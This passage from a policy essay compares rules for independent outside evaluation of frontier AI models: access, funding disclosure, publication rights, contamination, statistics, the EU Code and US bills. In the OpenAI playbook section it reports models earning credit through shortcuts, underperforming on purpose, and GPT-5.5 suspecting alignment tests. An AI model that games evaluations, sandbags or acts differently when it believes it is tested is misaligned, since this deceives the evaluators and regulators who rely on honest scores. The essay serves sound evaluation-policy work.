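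On access, the forum recommends "providing only the minimum information necessary". Apollo Research would instead start from the access the company's own testers had. In a dispute, Apollo's approach would require the company to justify withholding access, rather than requiring the evaluator to justify getting it, as the forum's rule does.

The forum lists funding and the sharing of findings as subjects for future work, but it is more useful on methods. In its report, it asks whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles, and it warns against treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. University researchers could do this kind of review well. For example, a virologist could point out a missing step in a company's test plan without using the model, while the company could still change the test.

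OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on how to run a test. It asks evaluators to decide which of three claims they are testing: how capable a model is at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards hold up. A comparison needs equal conditions for every model, while the other two need the strongest setup that a capable user or attacker would have.

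OpenAI cites a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. The result at 10 million tokens understated what the model could do, so OpenAI wants such scores reported as lower bounds.

It also suggests reporting the average cost of a success, which is c/p if each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts at $20 each, an attacker could expect to pay $20/0.02, or $1,000, for a success, so the model is more dangerous than the percentage alone suggests.

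The playbook also lists five things that can distort a score: shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task, refusals, contamination, broken questions, and deliberate underperformance by the model. For example, METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from shortcuts.

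In its test of GPT-5.5, Apollo told the model that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of cases its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. Readers who saw only the scores would have been more reassured than they should have been.

This is good advice, and most of it would apply to a university's benchmark. Evaluators should be more cautious about one request, that people who test the abilities of OpenAI's models run at least one baseline in Codex, the company's own programming agent. OpenAI gives a sound reason, which is that many customers use the model that way and other software might make it look weaker. But the outside test then relies on software that OpenAI can change, so an evaluator should record the version of Codex and also report a result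 from software that OpenAI does not control.

The playbook does not discuss who pays evaluators or whether OpenAI may block their reports. OpenAI hopes the recommendations will inform national and international standards. If governments adopt them unchanged, the resulting standards would be strong on methods but leave payment and publication to private contracts.

### What government institutes recommend

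The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. It does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or how to interpret results. It therefore leaves out much of what METR and Apollo do, but it suits a university group that wants to run a question set on several models.

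Its most important rule is that evaluators must not choose a model's instructions and settings using the same questions that produce its final score. Evaluators often try several options to get the best performance from a model. If they report the score on the questions they used to pick the best option, part of that score will be luck, as when a developer picks the best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. The network therefore divides the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore, 70 to 80 per cent to tune the settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

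This removes the bias but makes the final score less precise. A university benchmark with 200 questions would have only 40 to 60 left for the final test. With 50 questions and a score of 60 per cent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 14 points either way. The network says that its percentages are rough and that the number of questions matters more. A small group might do better to tune on another benchmark of the same type and keep all its own questions for the final score.

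The network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large difference may mean that the host is running the model badly. Such faults are common, so the comparison is worthwhile. But it could weaken an outside check if evaluators keep adjusting the settings until their score matches the developer's, because they would then only be reproducing the developer's number. They can avoid this by fixing the rules for adjusting settings beforehand. The network's glossary calls it best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before getting the model.

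The network's guidance does not require evaluators to disclose their funding, and it does not discuss who may publish the results. The advice from Canada's ISED, part of a series of posts by the network's members, covers funding through its rule on disclosing conflicts of interest.

It also calls for confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

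For sensitive findings, ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. This is a better starting point than choosing only between publishing and withholding, but evaluators still have to decide what belongs in each version, unless their contract with the developer already specifies it.

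ISED also wants evaluators to keep part of every benchmark private. It thinks that only withholding a large proportion would substantially reduce contamination, because developers can generate new training questions that resemble published ones. The institutes have not agreed on how much evaluators should share. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from a meeting of the network that this "remains an open question".

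The documents differ most on the subjects that cause most of the disputes between evaluators and developers:

| Source | Disclosure of funding and conflicts | Right to publish | Release of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum (AEF-1 and its 2026 letter) | Required; no pay that depends on findings | Evaluator keeps full editorial control | Openness about methods |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Not in the checklist | Developer may withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees them | One example question and the number of questions |
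| Frontier Model Forum | Funding left for future work | Left for future work | Shared benchmarks as a future aim |
| OpenAI (playbook) | Not covered | Not covered; detail is subject to confidentiality | Private or new tasks preferred |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Not covered | Not covered | Private questions or answers reduce contamination |
| ISED | Required | Level of detail depends on the audience | Part of the data withheld, probably a large part |

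The last column shows the most agreement, because everyone who runs tests has the same problem with contamination. Only the evaluators' forum asks for editorial control. Developers have an obvious reason to leave that subject out, and the institutes may have one too, since they rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Conference rules

Academics who build benchmarks also have to meet the rules of the conferences that publish their papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a separate track for work on datasets and evaluation. In 2025 the track began requiring authors to put new datasets on a public hosting site, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Reviewers had to be able to open the data without asking the authors for it. The organisers could reject a paper without review if it broke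 these rules.

These rules make it much easier for others to find errors, as they did in SWE-bench. But they are in tension with ISED's advice to withhold much of the data. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random half of the data, let reviewers inspect the rest in confidence, and say in the paper who holds it.

NeurIPS instructs authors in its paper template to declare competing interests and funding, which it describes as "financial activities supporting the submitted work". Authors add this statement only to the final version, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. Reviewers may therefore accept a benchmark without knowing that a company on its leaderboard paid for it. Anonymity protects little-known authors from prejudice, but it also prevents the people who examine the method most closely from taking the sponsor into account.

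The template's instruction does not mention free access to models, so a careful author would declare $10,000 in credits from a company whose model the paper ranks first, but another might consider them an ordinary research tool. The conference could settle this by asking authors for one sentence naming any company that gave them credits or early access, the market value of each, and whether the company saw the questions before publication. This would take authors almost no work, and it would have given FrontierMath's first readers the information they most needed.

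### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has the most detailed official rules on outside evaluators. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

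A company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own staff. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the company started looking for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

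The company chooses the evaluators, who need relevant expertise and good information security and must agree to protect confidential information. The Code creates no fund for evaluations, so the company will usually pay the evaluators unless they have their own funding. Their reports, where available, go to the EU's AI Office with the company's report on the model. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The public may see only a summary of the company's report.

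A separate part of the Code is more useful to universities. After a release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and, if one exists, a version with few safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission. It also may not retaliate with lawsuits or account suspensions against people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. That policy normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days.

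These terms come close to what researchers asked for in the 2024 safe-harbour letter and are much better than those of the American credit programmes. But they leave the company a lot of discretion. It decides how many evaluators are "adequate", and the Code gives rejected applicants no right to be admitted. The terms also apply only to research on systemic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

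According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, to measure what they are supposed to measure, and to produce results that also apply outside the test. The Code's standard for evaluators' independence is less settled. The AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published a European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

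Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refused all outside evaluation would risk a fine only if it could not show that it had met its legal duties another way.

### American bills and the White House Accord

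The United States has no comparable national law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they have selected. That is slightly too strong, since METR and others have tested public models without the developers' involvement, but it fairly describes testing before release. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

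The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys several other plans that lawmakers have proposed. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Unlike the voluntary standards, a compulsory audit means developers cannot refuse outside examination, though they may still be able to choose the auditor. Companies listed on a stock exchange, for example, must have their accounts audited but still pick and pay the accounting firm. The independence of AI audits will therefore depend as much on rules about who appoints and pays the auditor as on the requirement to have an audit.

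A yearly audit is also better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. By the end of June 2026, outside evaluators had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A yearly auditor could check whether the company tests every model properly, but would have to rely on other people's tests of most models.

Under California's bill SB 813, the state designates private verification bodies and developers decide whether to use them. In an early version, from 2025, the attorney general would have designated these bodies, and developers they certified could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. Developers that stayed out would have gone without that defence but faced no other penalty.

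A legal defence gives companies a strong reason to volunteer, but it also makes a careless certificate more harmful, because an injured person could find it harder to win compensation. Designation settles which bodies are qualified, but not which of them evaluates a particular developer. If developers can choose, they may prefer the most lenient body, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want a separate fund to assign evaluators.

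The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors have to check.

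Since the companies hire the auditors, they choose them and will probably pay them. There are deadlines for appointing auditors and setting standards for controls, but none for publishing what the auditors find. A company that missed the deadline might annoy the government but would not break any law. Companies also have some freedom to decide what counts as compliance, and OpenAI has already described its embedded evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

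### Which rules anyone can enforce

| Rule | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Readers can criticise the evaluator, if they find out |
| STREAM | Readers can grade the report and publish the gaps |
| NeurIPS's rules on hosting data | The organisers can reject the paper |
| NeurIPS's rules on declaring funding | The organisers depend largely on authors' honesty |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission can investigate and fine a company that breaches the AI Act |
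| White House Accord | No legal penalty |

Rules are easiest to enforce when they cover things others can see, such as whether a dataset is online. Hidden payments and quiet threats to withdraw access are much harder to detect. If readers punish only the evaluators who disclose, evaluators will disclose less. Bak-Coleman found most of his examples in public records and METR's own disclosures, so he would have had less to criticise in a more secretive evaluator.

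The accounting review that Gyges suggested for METR would reduce this problem if every evaluator adopted it. An accountant who checked the answers on the AEF-1 checklist against contracts and bank records would catch false answers as well as missing ones.

### Whether the rules suit academic research

Most of these rules concern catastrophes. STREAM covers chemical and biological weapons, the EU Code covers systemic risks, and the Frontier Model Forum's report covers severe harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect AI companies more than the public. A right of access that applies only to research on weapons and cyberattacks is of little use to a researcher studying whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than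 in English.

There is a reasonable case for starting with catastrophes, because they could do the most damage and outsiders depend more on developers' cooperation to test for them. McCaslin and colleagues also expect other fields could adapt STREAM fairly easily. Much of it already applies, since a study of medical advice, like a weapons test, should report the model version, the number of questions and how it graded the answers.

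The objection is stronger on cost. Suppose a standard calls for ten runs under each of two sets of conditions. For 50 agent tasks at $20 an attempt, that costs $20,000, or twenty times the usual research credit from OpenAI or Anthropic. If journals and regulators came to expect this from everyone, many universities would not meet the standard, though companies and well-funded non-profits would. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recognises the problem but has not decided which steps a group with little money should prioritise.

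ISED offers a partial answer, that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and likely effects. A doctoral student with a small benchmark could state on one page, at no cost, who paid for the work, which model and settings she used, how she scored the answers and how uncertain the result is. Repeated agent runs and human comparison groups could be reserved for tests that a company or government will use to decide whether to release a model.
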